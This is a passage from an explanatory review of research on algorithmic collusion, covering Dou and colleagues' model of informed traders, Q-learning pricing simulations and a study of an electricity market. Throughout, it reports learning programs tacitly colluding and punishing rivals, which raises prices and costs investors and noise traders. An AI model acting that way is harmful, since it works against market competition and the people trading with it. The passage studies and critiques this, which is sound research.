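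In Kyle's own market, where ξ is zero, these results reverse. The market maker absorbs every order in full, so the paper's liquidity measure is 1 whether or not the traders collude. But price impact and noise traders' losses both rise by about 6% when two competing traders form a cartel. Whether collusion reduces liquidity therefore depends on the measure and the kind of market.

Collusion also hides more from outsiders when noise already obscures the informed traders' orders. An outsider who sees the order flow and knows the traders' strategy can remove all but 1/(1 + informativeness) of the original variance in the value. With ξ at 500, σ_v at 1 and σ_u at 0.1, less than one part in six million remains even under a cartel, although the cartel cuts informativeness to 9/16 of its competitive level. With σ_u at 100, the remaining share rises from 8% under competition to 14% under a cartel.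 In Kyle's market, by contrast, it rises from a third to a half whatever the noise.

### Policing a cartel through the price

A cartel member that expects its rival to buy 30 units earns the most by buying 45. The price then rises to €107.50, the deviating trader earns €202.50 instead of €180, and the rival's profit drops to €135. If both compete from then on, each earns €20 less per period than in the cartel. If traders could see each other's orders and every period brought a gap of €12, the threat of permanent competition would deter this deviation as long as the discount factor was at least 0.53.

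Collusion is harder to sustain when the news is large, because the gain from deviating grows with the square of the gap. If today's gap is €24 and later ones are expected to be about €12, the discount factor has to be at least 0.82 for collusion to hold. Goods markets are similar in a boom, when a seller has the most to gain from undercutting.

Because traders in the model cannot see each other's orders, Dou and colleagues let them use a price-trigger strategy like the one Green and Porter described for goods markets. After good news, the traders compare the price with the average price that collusive orders would produce given the asset's value. If the price exceeds that average by more than ω standard deviations of the noise, they switch with probability η to competitive trading, starting in the next period and lasting for a limited number of periods. After bad news, they check whether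 the price is too low. They can make this check better than an outsider because they know the asset's value and therefore roughly what the price should have been.

In the example, buying 45 units instead of 30 raises the price by €1.50. If noise orders have a standard deviation of 5 units, the extra 15 units equal three standard deviations. A trigger set at two standard deviations would then catch the deviation 84% of the time and give a false alarm in 2.3% of periods without one. If the standard deviation is 50 units, a trigger still set at two standard deviations catches the deviation only 4.5% of the time, with the same rate of false alarms. The extra risk of punishment is then too small to discourage anyone unless the punishment is very costly, and false alarms would impose that cost on traders who had not deviated.

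Price triggers also fail when information-insensitive investors are scarce, for a reason specific to asset markets. Collusion needs prices that reveal a deviation and a price impact low enough to leave the traders a profit. When ξ is small relative to θ, the market maker mainly estimates the value from the orders, so heavy informed trading reveals the traders' information. They have to keep their orders small relative to the noise, and the price then reveals little about any one trader's actions. In Kyle's market, a member of a two-trader cartel that deviates on news of typical size moves the price by only a quarter of a standard deviation of noise. Reducing the noise doesn't make deviations easier to detect, because everyone's orders shrink with it.

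Dou and colleagues prove that, with the other parameters held constant, price-trigger collusion is infeasible if σ_u is large enough or if ξ is small enough relative to θ. The result for noise (σ_u) follows the logic of Sannikov and Skrzypacz, although the time between decisions is fixed here, unlike in their theorem.

The simulations test the second condition less cleanly than the first. To represent a market with few information-insensitive investors, Dou and colleagues set ξ at 5 and keep θ at 0.1. Under their pricing formula, the market maker then gives its estimate of the value a weight of only 0.4%, and λ is still close to 1/ξ. This market is far from Kyle's and closer to the original market with the noise a hundred times larger relative to ξ.

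### Collusion through mistaken estimates

Dou and colleagues describe learning-bias collusion as an experience-based equilibrium, a concept from Fershtman and Pakes. Each trader chooses the action it rates highest, and its ratings must be right for the actions it regularly takes but may be wrong for others. In the example, both traders correctly expect 30 units to earn €180. If both also believe that 45 units would earn €170, neither tries it, so neither discovers that it would earn €202.50.

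The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists for every level of noise and every ξ, and that it can support any trading intensity from the cartel level up to, but not including, the competitive level. The equilibrium allows almost any belief about untried actions, so the result shows that learning bias could sustain collusion in any of these settings, but not that a given group of traders would develop it, which depends on how they learn.

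*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) calls a similar outcome "pseudo-collusion", in which traders cooperate at their own short-term expense without any punishment scheme. Earlier theories of collusion among traders, which Dou and colleagues review, relied on the threat of punishment.

To get more definite predictions, Dou and colleagues study one particular mistake, an exaggerated dislike of noise. If a trader's order is χ times the gap between v and v̄, the trader behaves as if it paid an extra cost of ςχ²σ_u²/2, where ς measures the strength of the bias. With λ held fixed and σ_v set to 1, as in the paper, each trader's order works out as

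(v − v̄)/[(I + 1)λ + ςσ_u²]

The bias adds one term to the denominator of the competitive order. For two traders, an extra term equal to λ produces the cartel order. A term half that size gives a collusion index of 0.82, so the traders still earn most of the cartel's extra profit. Orders smaller than the cartel's would reduce profits again, so the paper considers only orders at least as large as the cartel's.

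### The effects of noise, patience and the number of traders

| Change | Collusion through price triggers | Collusion through learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Weaker | Stronger |
| More patient traders | Stronger | No effect |
| More informed traders | Weaker, once there are many | Weaker |

The formula for biased traders explains the right-hand column. More noise makes the extra term larger, so orders shrink towards the cartel level. The discount factor doesn't appear because these traders don't weigh a gain today against a punishment later. With more traders, each one's bias has less effect on the total. A bias that produces a perfect cartel with two traders produces an index of 0.69 with four and 0.37 with nine.

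Noise has opposite effects on profits under the two mechanisms, so researchers can tell them apart by varying the noise in a simulation and seeing whether profits rise or fall. Varying the traders' patience is a cleaner test, because patience should have no effect on profits under learning bias.

In both cases, the paper predicts that weaker collusion brings higher informativeness, higher liquidity and lower mispricing, but it measures each relative to what a perfect cartel would produce in the same market. A noisier market can therefore be closer to competition by this standard and still have less informative prices. Suppose the standard deviation of noise doubles in a market with a large ξ, and this breaks up a perfect cartel of two. The end of the cartel multiplies informativeness by 16/9, but the extra noise divides it by four, so informativeness falls to 4/9 of its earlier level.

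The prediction for liquidity under learning bias also holds only if ξ is large enough. One reason is that the liquidity measure depends on the size of the market maker's inventory response but not its direction. As noise increases, the response shrinks to zero and then changes sign, so measured liquidity becomes infinite at one noise level and falls on either side of it. Close to that level, a market with a cartel can appear more liquid than a competitive one.

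### How trading differs from selling goods

A market maker revises its estimate of an asset's value when more orders arrive, so the demand that informed traders face depends on their own strategy. This differs from most product markets, where customers do not usually revise their opinion of a product because a shop sold more of it. In Kyle's market, a cartel's smaller orders make each unit of order flow a stronger sign of news, so the market maker raises the price impact, λ. The gain from forming a cartel of two is therefore about 6%, instead of the 12.5% it would be if λ stayed fixed.

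Informed traders also normally hold back. In Kyle's model, a lone trader who knows an asset's value buys only half as much as it would take to raise the price to that value. A perfect cartel places the same total order, so an observer cannot tell from order flow alone whether a market has one informed trader or several colluding ones.

A cartel of informed traders keeps the price too low after good news and too high after bad news, so whether it harms buyers or sellers depends on the news. A cartel of shops, by contrast, always overcharges its customers. Suppose an asset is worth €112 after good news, and collusion keeps its price at €106 instead of €108. Investors who sell to the cartel receive €2 less, while a noise trader who buys at that price pays €2 less and is better off.

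### Which assumptions carry the results

The strongest assumption in the large-ξ market is that the market maker sets prices almost entirely to keep its inventory near zero. In the worked example, competing traders buy 80 units with almost no noise, so the market maker can infer that the asset is worth €112, but it still sets a price of €108. A second dealer who saw the same order flow could buy at €108 and make a nearly certain €4 a unit. In Kyle's model, competition between market makers rules this out by forcing the price to equal the expected value. Price-trigger collusion therefore depends on something that keeps other well-informed dealers from correcting the price, such as limits on their holdings. Dou and colleagues argue that inventory costs and rigid investors are realistic features of financial markets, but how large they are in any particular market is an empirical question.

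In the model, all informed traders also know the same asset value. If their forecasts differed, an unexpectedly high price could mean that a rival had cheated or had received better news, so a price trigger would be harder to use. When one asset trades over many periods, a trader that deviates uses up information its rivals had hoped to trade on later, so deviating is more tempting than in the model, where new assets keep arriving.

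The effect of noise on learning bias depends on treating ς as a fixed number. The formula assumes that traders become more timid as noise increases, but it doesn't explain why a learning program would do so. Dou and colleagues base their explanation on how Q-learning updates its estimates after large losses. The paper was also still provisional in July 2025, when they listed it as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

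In a workshop discussion of Dou and colleagues' paper, the economist Hao Yang contrasted the traders in the theory with the programs it is meant to explain. The traders know how the market works, anticipate their rivals' actions and know that their rivals reason the same way. A Q-learning program starts with none of this knowledge and has no model of its opponents. Yang found it "mysterious" that such programs could still end up behaving as the price-trigger theory predicts, and questioned whether similar behaviour shows that they have learned the same principles.

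## Simulations of pricing algorithms in goods markets

Theory cannot predict whether Q-learning programs that remember past prices will collude, so economists test them in simulated markets. Most of this work builds on or challenges the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Earlier simulations had also produced high prices, but researchers had examined the prices and profits, not the strategies behind them.

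### The experiment of Calvano and colleagues

Two sellers offer similar products, and each customer buys one of them or nothing. Sales follow the logit formula, which economists often use to describe real industries. In the version that Calvano and colleagues use, seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

where p is a seller's price, a is the quality of its product and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The number μ measures how different the products are. The smaller it is, the more customers a price cut wins. With a cost of 1, a quality of 2 for both products, a₀ at 0 and μ at 0.25, the competitive price works out at about 1.47 and the cartel price at about 1.92.

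The 15 prices on each program's list run in equal steps of about 0.04, from just below the competitive price to just above the cartel price. The programs have no information about demand or costs. Each session runs until neither program's top-ranked price has changed in any of the 225 possible states for 100,000 periods in a row. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. Nearly all sessions settled, taking 850,000 periods on average for combinations in the middle of the range tested.

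The average collusion index lay between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole range. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 0.85. According to the demand formula, the sellers would make the same profit if both charged about 1.77, a fifth more than the competitive price. But the two programs settled on a common price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37%, they settled on two different but constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually repeating every two periods.

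### What happened when one seller cheated

Calvano and colleagues investigated why neither program cut its price by forcing one to do so. They took a pair that had settled, made one seller charge the price that would earn it the most in a single period, and then returned control to its program. Both programs kept the strategies they had already learned, which rules out the coupled relearning that Banchio and Mantegazza described.

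Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, a common outcome in these sessions. If one cheats, its best one-period price cut under the demand formula is to about 1.62, which raises its profit that period by roughly a tenth. In the next period the rival cuts its price by about 13%, to around 1.54, and the cheater's own program charges only slightly more. Both then raise their prices step by step, usually returning to 1.78 within five to seven periods. Cheating reduces the cheater's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

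After a small price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next period. Punishment would produce this pattern, whereas a simple return to the earlier price level would not. Profits were also higher in settings with harsher punishment, with a correlation of 0.76. In the simplest theory, sellers punish a price cut forever, but the programs never learned to do this. They keep undercutting each other by accident while they are still exploring, so permanent punishment would leave them stuck at low prices.

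Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment work. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later losses counted for little, the index fell to 0.16. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than rounding to the nearest listed price would explain. In about half of the sessions, each program's prices were an exact best reply to the other's strategy, and on average a program could have gained only 0.2% by changing its strategy. The programs responded less accurately to unusual price combinations, so their punishments were seldom the best possible response.

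| Change to the market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller has half the other's costs | 0.76 |
| Random swings in demand | 0.80, or 0.70 if larger |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| A competitor enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The last change weakened the collusive strategies most. The programs reached an equilibrium in fewer than a tenth of the sessions, punishments were mild, and cheating was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Profits were still well above the competitive level, so punishment explains high profits less well in the changed market than in the original one.

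### Sellers who take turns

In that experiment, both sellers set their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considered this unlikely for real pricing software and had the sellers take turns. Their products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets all the customers, and each program sees only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, each program's table has 49 cells, compared with 3,375 in the market of Calvano and colleagues.

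In Klein's simulations, 667 of 1,000 runs, each 500,000 periods long, ended in a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither seller's program could improve on its strategy. In 241 of these, the sellers charged the full cartel price. Klein then forced one seller to cheat in those 241 runs. The two sellers undercut each other for a few periods until one of them jumped straight back to the cartel price. The recovery looks smooth when averaged over all runs only because the jumps came at different times.

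When the sellers could choose from 25 prices instead of seven, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Prices moved in Edgeworth cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. Average profits remained above the competitive benchmark, but the same seller always made the costly increase while the other benefited from it. The free rider was playing its best response, but the seller that kept raising its price could have earned more with a strategy it had not learned.

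Klein's benchmark for competition is a price cycle, because sellers who take turns setting prices would not compete them all the way down to cost. The finding of high profits is therefore more cautious than one based on a comparison with cost. Klein also notes that the programs did not outperform the people in an earlier laboratory experiment with the same kind of market, so humans may do just as well.

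### High prices that come from poor learning

Even before 2020, economists had reason to doubt that high prices in simulations were evidence of collusion. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak reported that Q-learning programs choosing how much to produce kept output below the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues point out that the effect was even stronger when the programs had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, conditions under which punishment cannot work.

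*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) isolated one cause by comparing two ways for pricing programs to update their estimates of what each price earns. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 to make, and customers buy a fixed amount from the cheaper seller as long as it charges no more than 10. The programs have no memory of past prices and are designed to maximize only today's profit. Under the first method, a program learns only about the price it charged. Under the second, it also calculates what each alternative price would have earned, given the rival's price.

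Programs that learned only from the price they charged settled at a median price of 8.34 over 100 runs, and never below 5.06. The median gives an index of about 0.79, close to the 0.85 of Calvano and colleagues, although neither program could punish the other. Programs that calculated what other prices would have earned all ended at 2.13, just above cost, after about 105 periods.

Suppose both programs charge 8 and each earns 3 per period. A program that charged slightly less would win the whole market and earn almost 6. But if that lower price earned nothing earlier, when the rival charged even less, the program's estimate of its profit may now be too low for the program to try it again, as in other cases of learning-bias collusion. A program that observes its rival's price and has a model of how customers choose can calculate that the lower price would earn almost 6 without trying it.

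Occasional random experiments lowered prices only a little. Programming in the fact that customers buy less when prices rise lowered them far more, because the programs could then correct some estimates for prices they had not charged. Asker and colleagues argue that even a simple shopkeeper knows this fact, so a program that learns only from the price it charged is an odd model of commercial software. Adding competitors also weakened the upward effect on prices, which nearly disappeared with five sellers.

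In further simulations, the programs had a memory of past prices and took future profits into account. Prices now rose above the competitive level even when the programs calculated what alternative prices would have earned, though by less than when they did not. The threat of punishment through lower future profits explains part of this increase. A comparison with programs that could not react to past prices showed that a significant part was unrelated to punishment.

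In *Collusion by Mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov traced high profits to programs that explore too little, and suggested that more sophisticated programs might therefore compete harder. The results of Calvano and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Within the range they tested, their profit index tended to be highest when the programs explored a great deal, and it fell only when the programs explored even more.

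The memoryless programs of Calvano and colleagues learned to compete, which is a better answer to the charge that high prices are just mistakes. But this defence covers only their main design, in which programs choose prices at random for a long time before settling. In one robustness check, they switched off random exploration and gave every price a very high starting estimate of profit, so that the programs would try each price until its estimate fell. The programs then colluded almost perfectly. Asker and colleagues start their programs in the same way. An index near 1 may therefore depend heavily on the starting estimates, and only a test of the learned strategies can distinguish this effect from collusion sustained by punishment.

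### How long the learning takes

Even if the programs learn to punish, they may learn too late to matter. If each period lasts five minutes, 850,000 periods take about eight years. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. They also object that the simulations commit competitors to using the same algorithm.

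The objection about time is serious because the programs discount future profits. At the discount factor of 0.95 that both Calvano and colleagues and Klein use, a euro earned 500 periods from now is worth less than a billionth of a cent today. Profits that arrive after several hundred thousand periods therefore add almost nothing to the sum that the program is supposed to maximise. A discount factor much closer to 1 would suit periods of a few minutes better, but Q-learning then works badly. Klein found that performance collapsed, and the index in Calvano and colleagues' market also began to fall.

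The waiting time is a problem even for a firm that treats 0.95 as only a technical setting and wants a program that earns well for years. Calvano and colleagues offer two replies. Profits started to rise long before the programs had finished learning, so some collusion can appear early. Firms would also presumably train a program in simulation before using it, much as engineers trained the Go program AlphaGo against itself before it faced professional players.

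They tested the second reply by splitting up pairs that had already learned to collude and matching each program with one from another pair. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs then recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time. That may still be slow for a shop, since 50,000 periods of five minutes last nearly six months.

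### Faster and deeper learners

Q-learning is slow because it learns about each price separately, so experience with a price of 1.78 doesn't help it evaluate 1.74. Deep reinforcement learning replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network, which can apply experience with one price to similar prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) used a program that also learns to model the other sellers' behaviour, and reported that slightly more complex algorithms can overcome common doubts about whether algorithmic collusion is feasible in practice.

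Other recent evidence points the opposite way. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs with each other and with copies of themselves in a market for identical goods. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were close to the competitive price. PPO, one of the seven and a widely used deep reinforcement learning method, moved towards the competitive price both in this market and in one with differentiated products.

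The main exception was UCB, a method that favours options whose potential is still uncertain. Two copies of it kept prices near the maximum. Hansen, Misra and Pai also used UCB, and their programs' price experiments became coordinated.

The 2026 results also support what Asker and colleagues found about information. When both programs used the rival's price to work out what other prices would have earned, they were competing within 10,000 periods. Pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods. None of the seven programs was the tabular Q-learning program of Calvano and colleagues, so the results do not contradict the finding that such programs can learn to punish. But replacing Q-learning with a more modern method will not necessarily increase collusion, and may well reduce it.

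### An electricity market with two explanations for high prices

Electricity generators sell to the same market repeatedly, often with few competitors, and limits on power lines can shield them from competition. High prices are easy to find in these markets, but it is hard to tell whether they result from collusion. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) used deep reinforcement learning to train four generators on a small simulated grid. Each generator decides how far to bid above its true cost. The grid operator then picks the cheapest way to meet demand, and prices can differ by location. A generator sees these prices and its own profit but not its rivals' bids, much like the firms in Green and Porter's model.

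The study covers 18 versions of the market, which differ in demand, in the generators' costs and in whether the lines can become congested. Prices rose well above cost mainly when they could. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three of these congested markets for closer examination, using three criteria for tacit collusion:

- **Punishment of deviation.** One generator switches to maximising its immediate profit. The others should respond with lower bids that hurt it, and later return to their old bids.
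- **Unsustainability under shortsight.** The generators learn again with very little memory and almost no interest in the future. High prices should become harder to sustain.
- **Short-term profitability of deviations.** The generators take turns switching to their best immediate reply. The first to switch should gain at once, but end up with less than before as the others follow.

| Market | Punishment | Shortsight | Short-term profitability |
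|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Met | Met | Met |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Met | Met | Met |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | Not met | Not met | Not met |

In the market with medium demand, a generator that deviated kept its gain because its rivals did not lower their bids in a coordinated way. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high price to structural market power, in which congested lines leave buyers with few alternatives, so a generator can charge more whatever its competitors do. In the market with low demand and medium cost differences, two of the three rivals punished the deviation while the third hardly reacted. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the third left the cost of punishing to the other two because its help was not needed.

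The result for shortsight is weaker than the table suggests. Generators without memory and foresight did not consistently bid lower, although the criterion implies that they should. They did stop reacting to a deviation in the two low-demand markets, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as support. But the two researchers acknowledge that market power from the grid also keeps prices up in these markets. Their measure of competition doesn't separate this market power from collusion, because it assumes that every generator bids its true cost. Under the competitive benchmark, where each generator plays its best reply, a few large generators on a congested grid could already charge more than their true cost.

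The training was also less independent than it would be in a real market. During training, the part of each generator's program that evaluates its decisions, but not the part that places bids, could use information about the whole market, which competing companies would not normally share. The study therefore shows that punishment can emerge from programs that never communicate when they bid, but not that it would emerge if each firm trained its program alone.

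### From simulated sellers to real ones

These experiments show that programs can learn to punish a price cut without being told to, and the forced deviations show how they do it. The outcome changes easily with the number of prices a program can choose from, its starting estimates or the information it uses. Klein's 1,000 runs, of which 667 were collusive, repeated one simulated market with different random choices, so the two-thirds rate is not an estimate of how many real markets with pricing software would become collusive.

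Estimating collusion in real markets would require knowing which pricing programs firms use, how they train them and which competitors the programs face. Little of this is public, and Klein thinks it unlikely that any firm relies on Q-learning alone. Calvano and colleagues added complications to their model one at a time and left out some that matter in practice, such as lasting cost changes that only one firm can see. If a firm's costs could change in this way, a rival would have to work out whether the firm had cut its price to cheat or because its costs had fallen.

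The objection about learning time is weaker in financial markets, where millions of interactions can happen within days or even hours. Calvano and colleagues note that their results do not carry over directly, because supply and demand work differently there and traders usually have less market power. They add that even a small effect on prices could bring large profits.

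## Simulations of informed traders: lower informativeness and more mispricing

To test their theory, Dou and colleagues replaced the model's informed traders with two Q-learning programs. Each program receives the current asset's value and its own profit, but no information about how the market sets prices or whether a rival exists.

### The simulated market

Each period brings a new asset, whose value takes one of ten equally likely levels. A program takes as inputs this value, the previous asset's value and the previous price rounded to one of 31 levels. It then picks one of 15 order sizes. Its table has 46,500 cells, compared with 3,375 in the goods market of Calvano and colleagues.

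The rest of the market follows the model, except that the market maker must also learn. It uses data from the last 10,000 periods to estimate how strongly information-insensitive investors react to the price and how much the total order reveals about the asset's value, then puts both estimates into the model's pricing formula. Dou and colleagues report that the results also hold when the market maker uses Q-learning.

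The programs begin by choosing mostly at random, and through this exploration alone each tries every order size about 1.3 million times. A session ends when neither program has changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and each session took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

The 15 order sizes run only from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one. In the earlier example, two traders know that an asset is worth €112 while everyone else expects €100, and each unit of net buying adds 10 cents to the price. Competing traders buy 40 units each and cartel members buy 30, so the order sizes would run from 29 to 41. Two programs that picked sizes at random would average 35 units each and have a collusion index of about 0.68, so a high index is weak evidence of collusion in this market.

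### Little noise: the programs watch the price

In the main low-noise setting, information-insensitive investors are plentiful and noise orders have a standard deviation of 0.1 units. The index averages about 0.75, and profits are about 10% above the competitive level. That is not far from what random choice would produce. But when Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, the index fell to zero. The programs can therefore learn to compete in this market, and their extra profit depends on seeing the previous price.

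To find out how the programs use the price, Dou and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning and added an unexpected order to the noise traders' orders for one period. The extra order always moved the price against the programs. After good news, for example, it was a purchase, which made the asset more expensive for them. The resulting price was similar to what would follow if one of the programs had traded too heavily.

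When the extra order was 0.25% of a program's average order, the programs did not respond on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount in all three cases. A price trigger would produce this pattern, because the response depends on whether the price crosses the threshold, not by how much. The retaliation continued more weakly for a second period, although the programs' memory covers only one period. The heavy trading in the first period probably moved the price far enough to trigger more retaliation.

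That the programs did not respond to the smallest shock is weaker evidence of a trigger than it looks. According to the paper's description of how the programs record prices, that shock moves the price by only about a tenth of the gap between neighbouring recorded price levels, so they would usually not have detected it. Dou and colleagues also show that a theoretical price-trigger strategy produces similar responses. But they chose the trigger, the length of the punishment and its probability to match the simulation, so only the pattern of the responses tests the theory, not their size.

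In another test, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded heavily and earned less than usual. The deviating program took part in its own punishment, as in the experiment of Calvano and colleagues. Further tests suggested that neither program could gain by changing its strategy slightly. However, the strategies do not form the theoretical equilibrium, which requires a best reply in every situation that could arise.

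### How two programs learn a price trigger

The programs don't reason about each other, so Dou and colleagues explain the result by the order in which the estimates change. The example shows how this could work.

1. While both programs explore, each faces a rival that buys 35 units on average. Buying 41 units then earns about €180 and buying 30 earns €165, so the programs come out of this phase preferring large orders.
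2. Once both place large orders, each earns only about €160. Their estimates for large orders fall, whatever the last price was.
3. The estimate for 30 units still dates from the exploration phase. After a moderate price move it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and the programs try small orders. If both do so, each earns €180. Small orders also lead to another moderate price move, so the same situation comes up again and the estimate keeps rising.
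4. After a strong price move, large orders remain the programs' preferred choice. A heavy trade by one program is therefore followed by heavy trading from both.

The third step is the hardest to explain. A program that switches to 30 units while its rival still buys 40 earns only €150, less than if it had not switched, so the two have to switch at about the same time. This resembles the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found, in which outdated estimates lead both players back to cooperation together. Dou and colleagues call their account heuristic, and no theorem shows that a given pair of programs will complete this step.

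### A lot of noise: nobody retaliates

When noise orders have a standard deviation of 100 units and Dou and colleagues force one program to trade heavily, that program gains at its rival's expense and then returns to its usual order. The rival does not change its orders in response. The same happens at both low and high noise when the market has few information-insensitive investors.

With 100 units of noise and many information-insensitive investors, each program still earns about 54 per period, much the same as with little noise. By the model's formulas, each would earn about 49 under competition and 55 in a perfect cartel. Each program has learned not to trade more heavily, although doing so alone would earn it more and its rival would do nothing to stop it.

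Dou and colleagues call the cause over-pruning, meaning that the program discards aggressive orders after bad luck and doesn't return to them. Suppose that noise traders in the example buy or sell 100 units with equal probability, which moves the price by €10, and the rival buys 30 units.

| Order | Profit if noise traders buy | Profit if noise traders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | −€120 | €480 | €180 |
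| 40 units | −€200 | €600 | €200 |

Ignoring future profits, suppose the program correctly estimates an expected profit of €200 from buying 40 units and €180 from buying 30, and its learning rate is 0.1. It buys 40 units, but noise traders happen to buy too, and its estimate for 40 units falls to €160. Since this is below €180, the program switches to 30 units, and the estimate for 40 stays at €160.

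Good luck has no such lasting effect. If noise traders had sold, the estimate for 40 units would have risen to €240. The program would then have kept buying 40 units, and later results would have pulled the estimate back down. So the program corrects an estimate that is too high, but may not correct one that is too low.

Bad luck can also lower the estimate for 30 units and send the program back to 40. But profit varies more on a larger order, so its estimate can get stuck further below the true value. The program stops switching once the estimate for one order is so low that ordinary bad luck no longer pushes the other order's estimate below it. The large order is more often the one left with the low estimate.

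In the main simulations the learning rate is 0.01, so it would take six unlucky trades in a row to push the estimate for 40 units below €180. Such runs are common over millions of periods. Longer training doesn't remove the problem, because a fixed learning rate makes each estimate mostly reflect the last few hundred results for that order. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that profits from learning bias rise with the learning rate, while the exploration rate has little effect.

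The reported profits suggest that the programs favour small orders, so the simpler explanation, that noise ruins their estimates and they choose almost at random, is probably incomplete. With a noise standard deviation of 250 units, each program earns about 54.5, which corresponds to an index of about 0.9. Random choice from the list would give only 0.68.

### Why profit is U-shaped in noise

As noise increases from a very low level, the collusion index first falls and then rises. At low noise, price triggers sustain the profits, but they work less well as noise makes heavy trading harder to recognise from the price. At high noise, more noise makes the losses on large orders more extreme and strengthens the learning bias. At intermediate levels, prices are too noisy for retaliation to work well but not noisy enough to create much bias.

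In the market with many information-insensitive investors, price triggers account for most of the collusion when the standard deviation of noise is below about 3 units, and learning bias accounts for most of it above about 20 units. The share of sessions that end in a price trigger falls from nearly all when there is very little noise to almost none when there is a lot. But even 20 units of noise move the price by only about 4% of the standard deviation of the asset's value. In Kyle's market, noise always moves the price by 50% of that standard deviation. So price triggers are common only when noise moves the price far less than it does in Kyle's market.

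The paper describes collusion as robust at every level of noise. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) is more cautious about the bottom of the U, describing the outcome as collusive when noise is low or high "but not in the middle".

### Effects on market quality

Dou and colleagues measure liquidity, informativeness and mispricing relative to a perfect cartel. As they increase the number of traders from two to nine, liquidity and informativeness rise, while mispricing and the index fall, though with little noise the index falls only from four traders onwards. When there is little noise, making the programs more patient raises the index and mispricing and lowers liquidity and informativeness. With a lot of noise, patience makes hardly any difference, as the theory of learning bias predicts.

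The example shows roughly how large the effects are. If both traders place equal orders, an index of 0.75 means each buys 35 units. The table assumes many information-insensitive investors and very little noise.

| | Competition | Index of 0.75 | Perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected price | €108 | €107 | €106 |
| Mispricing | €4 | €5 | €6 |
| Informativeness, relative to competition | 1 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
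| Liquidity, relative to competition | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

These effects follow almost automatically from the smaller orders. The simulations add to the theory by showing that the programs learn to place such orders. The absolute fall in liquidity is tiny, as the theory section showed.

Who loses money to the programs depends on the noise. These are the average gains and losses per period with many information-insensitive investors.

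| Standard deviation of noise | Two programs together | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +108 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +108 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +109 | +16 | −125 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that in noisy markets the programs earn their extra profit partly from noise traders. But the table shows noise traders' total losses, not the losses due to collusion. By the model's pricing formula, noise traders lose an average of 20 at the middle noise level even when the informed traders compete. The extra profit from collusion comes from the information-insensitive investors, as in the theory.

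### Collusion or ordinary trading?

The columnist Brown rejects the word "collusion" where there is no agreement and objects that it suggests wrongdoing. He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in the paper's 44 pages. The headline of his column describes the paper's findings as "just how markets work".

Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that he and his co-authors were looking for "implicit collusion that occurs between machines". Dou's comments to Fortune (2025) suggest that the result could matter whatever people call it, because financial regulators are meant to protect competition and market efficiency as well as stability.

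Brown is right that informed traders normally hold back. Even the lone trader in Kyle's model does, because a larger order would earn less. In the simulations, however, a program that places a larger order earns more that period at its rival's expense, so its restraint is not an ordinary best response. When there is little noise, the programs also punish each other for trading heavily, which would count as collusion even under the narrower definition of Calvano and colleagues.

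His objection is stronger when there is a lot of noise, because neither program then watches or punishes the other. Dou and colleagues compare the programs' behaviour in this case to risk aversion. Two cautious fund managers who had never heard of each other might also place small orders, even though each could raise their average profit at the other's expense by trading more. This would fit the paper's definition of collusion, but most people would call it caution. The managers, however, would be accepting lower profits to avoid risk, while the programs are supposed to maximise average profit and fail to do so. "Learning failure" describes this case better than "collusion", although the effect on prices is the same.

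### Training for billions of periods

A program that traded once a second during US stock market hours would need more than three years to complete 20 million periods, and over 8,000 years for 50 billion. Dou and colleagues agree that training in real time is impractical, but say that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first, much as developers train self-driving cars in virtual environments.

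This answers the objection about time, but a program trained in a private simulation learns to trade against whatever rivals its owner has put there, and these may differ from the ones it meets in the market. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, pricing programs lost most of their collusive profit when they first met rivals they had not trained with. Collusion through price triggers could break down in the same way, because it depends on both programs reacting to the same prices. Collusion through learning bias should survive a change of rival more easily, since a program that has learned to avoid large orders will place small ones against any rival.

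### Why no trader upgrades its program

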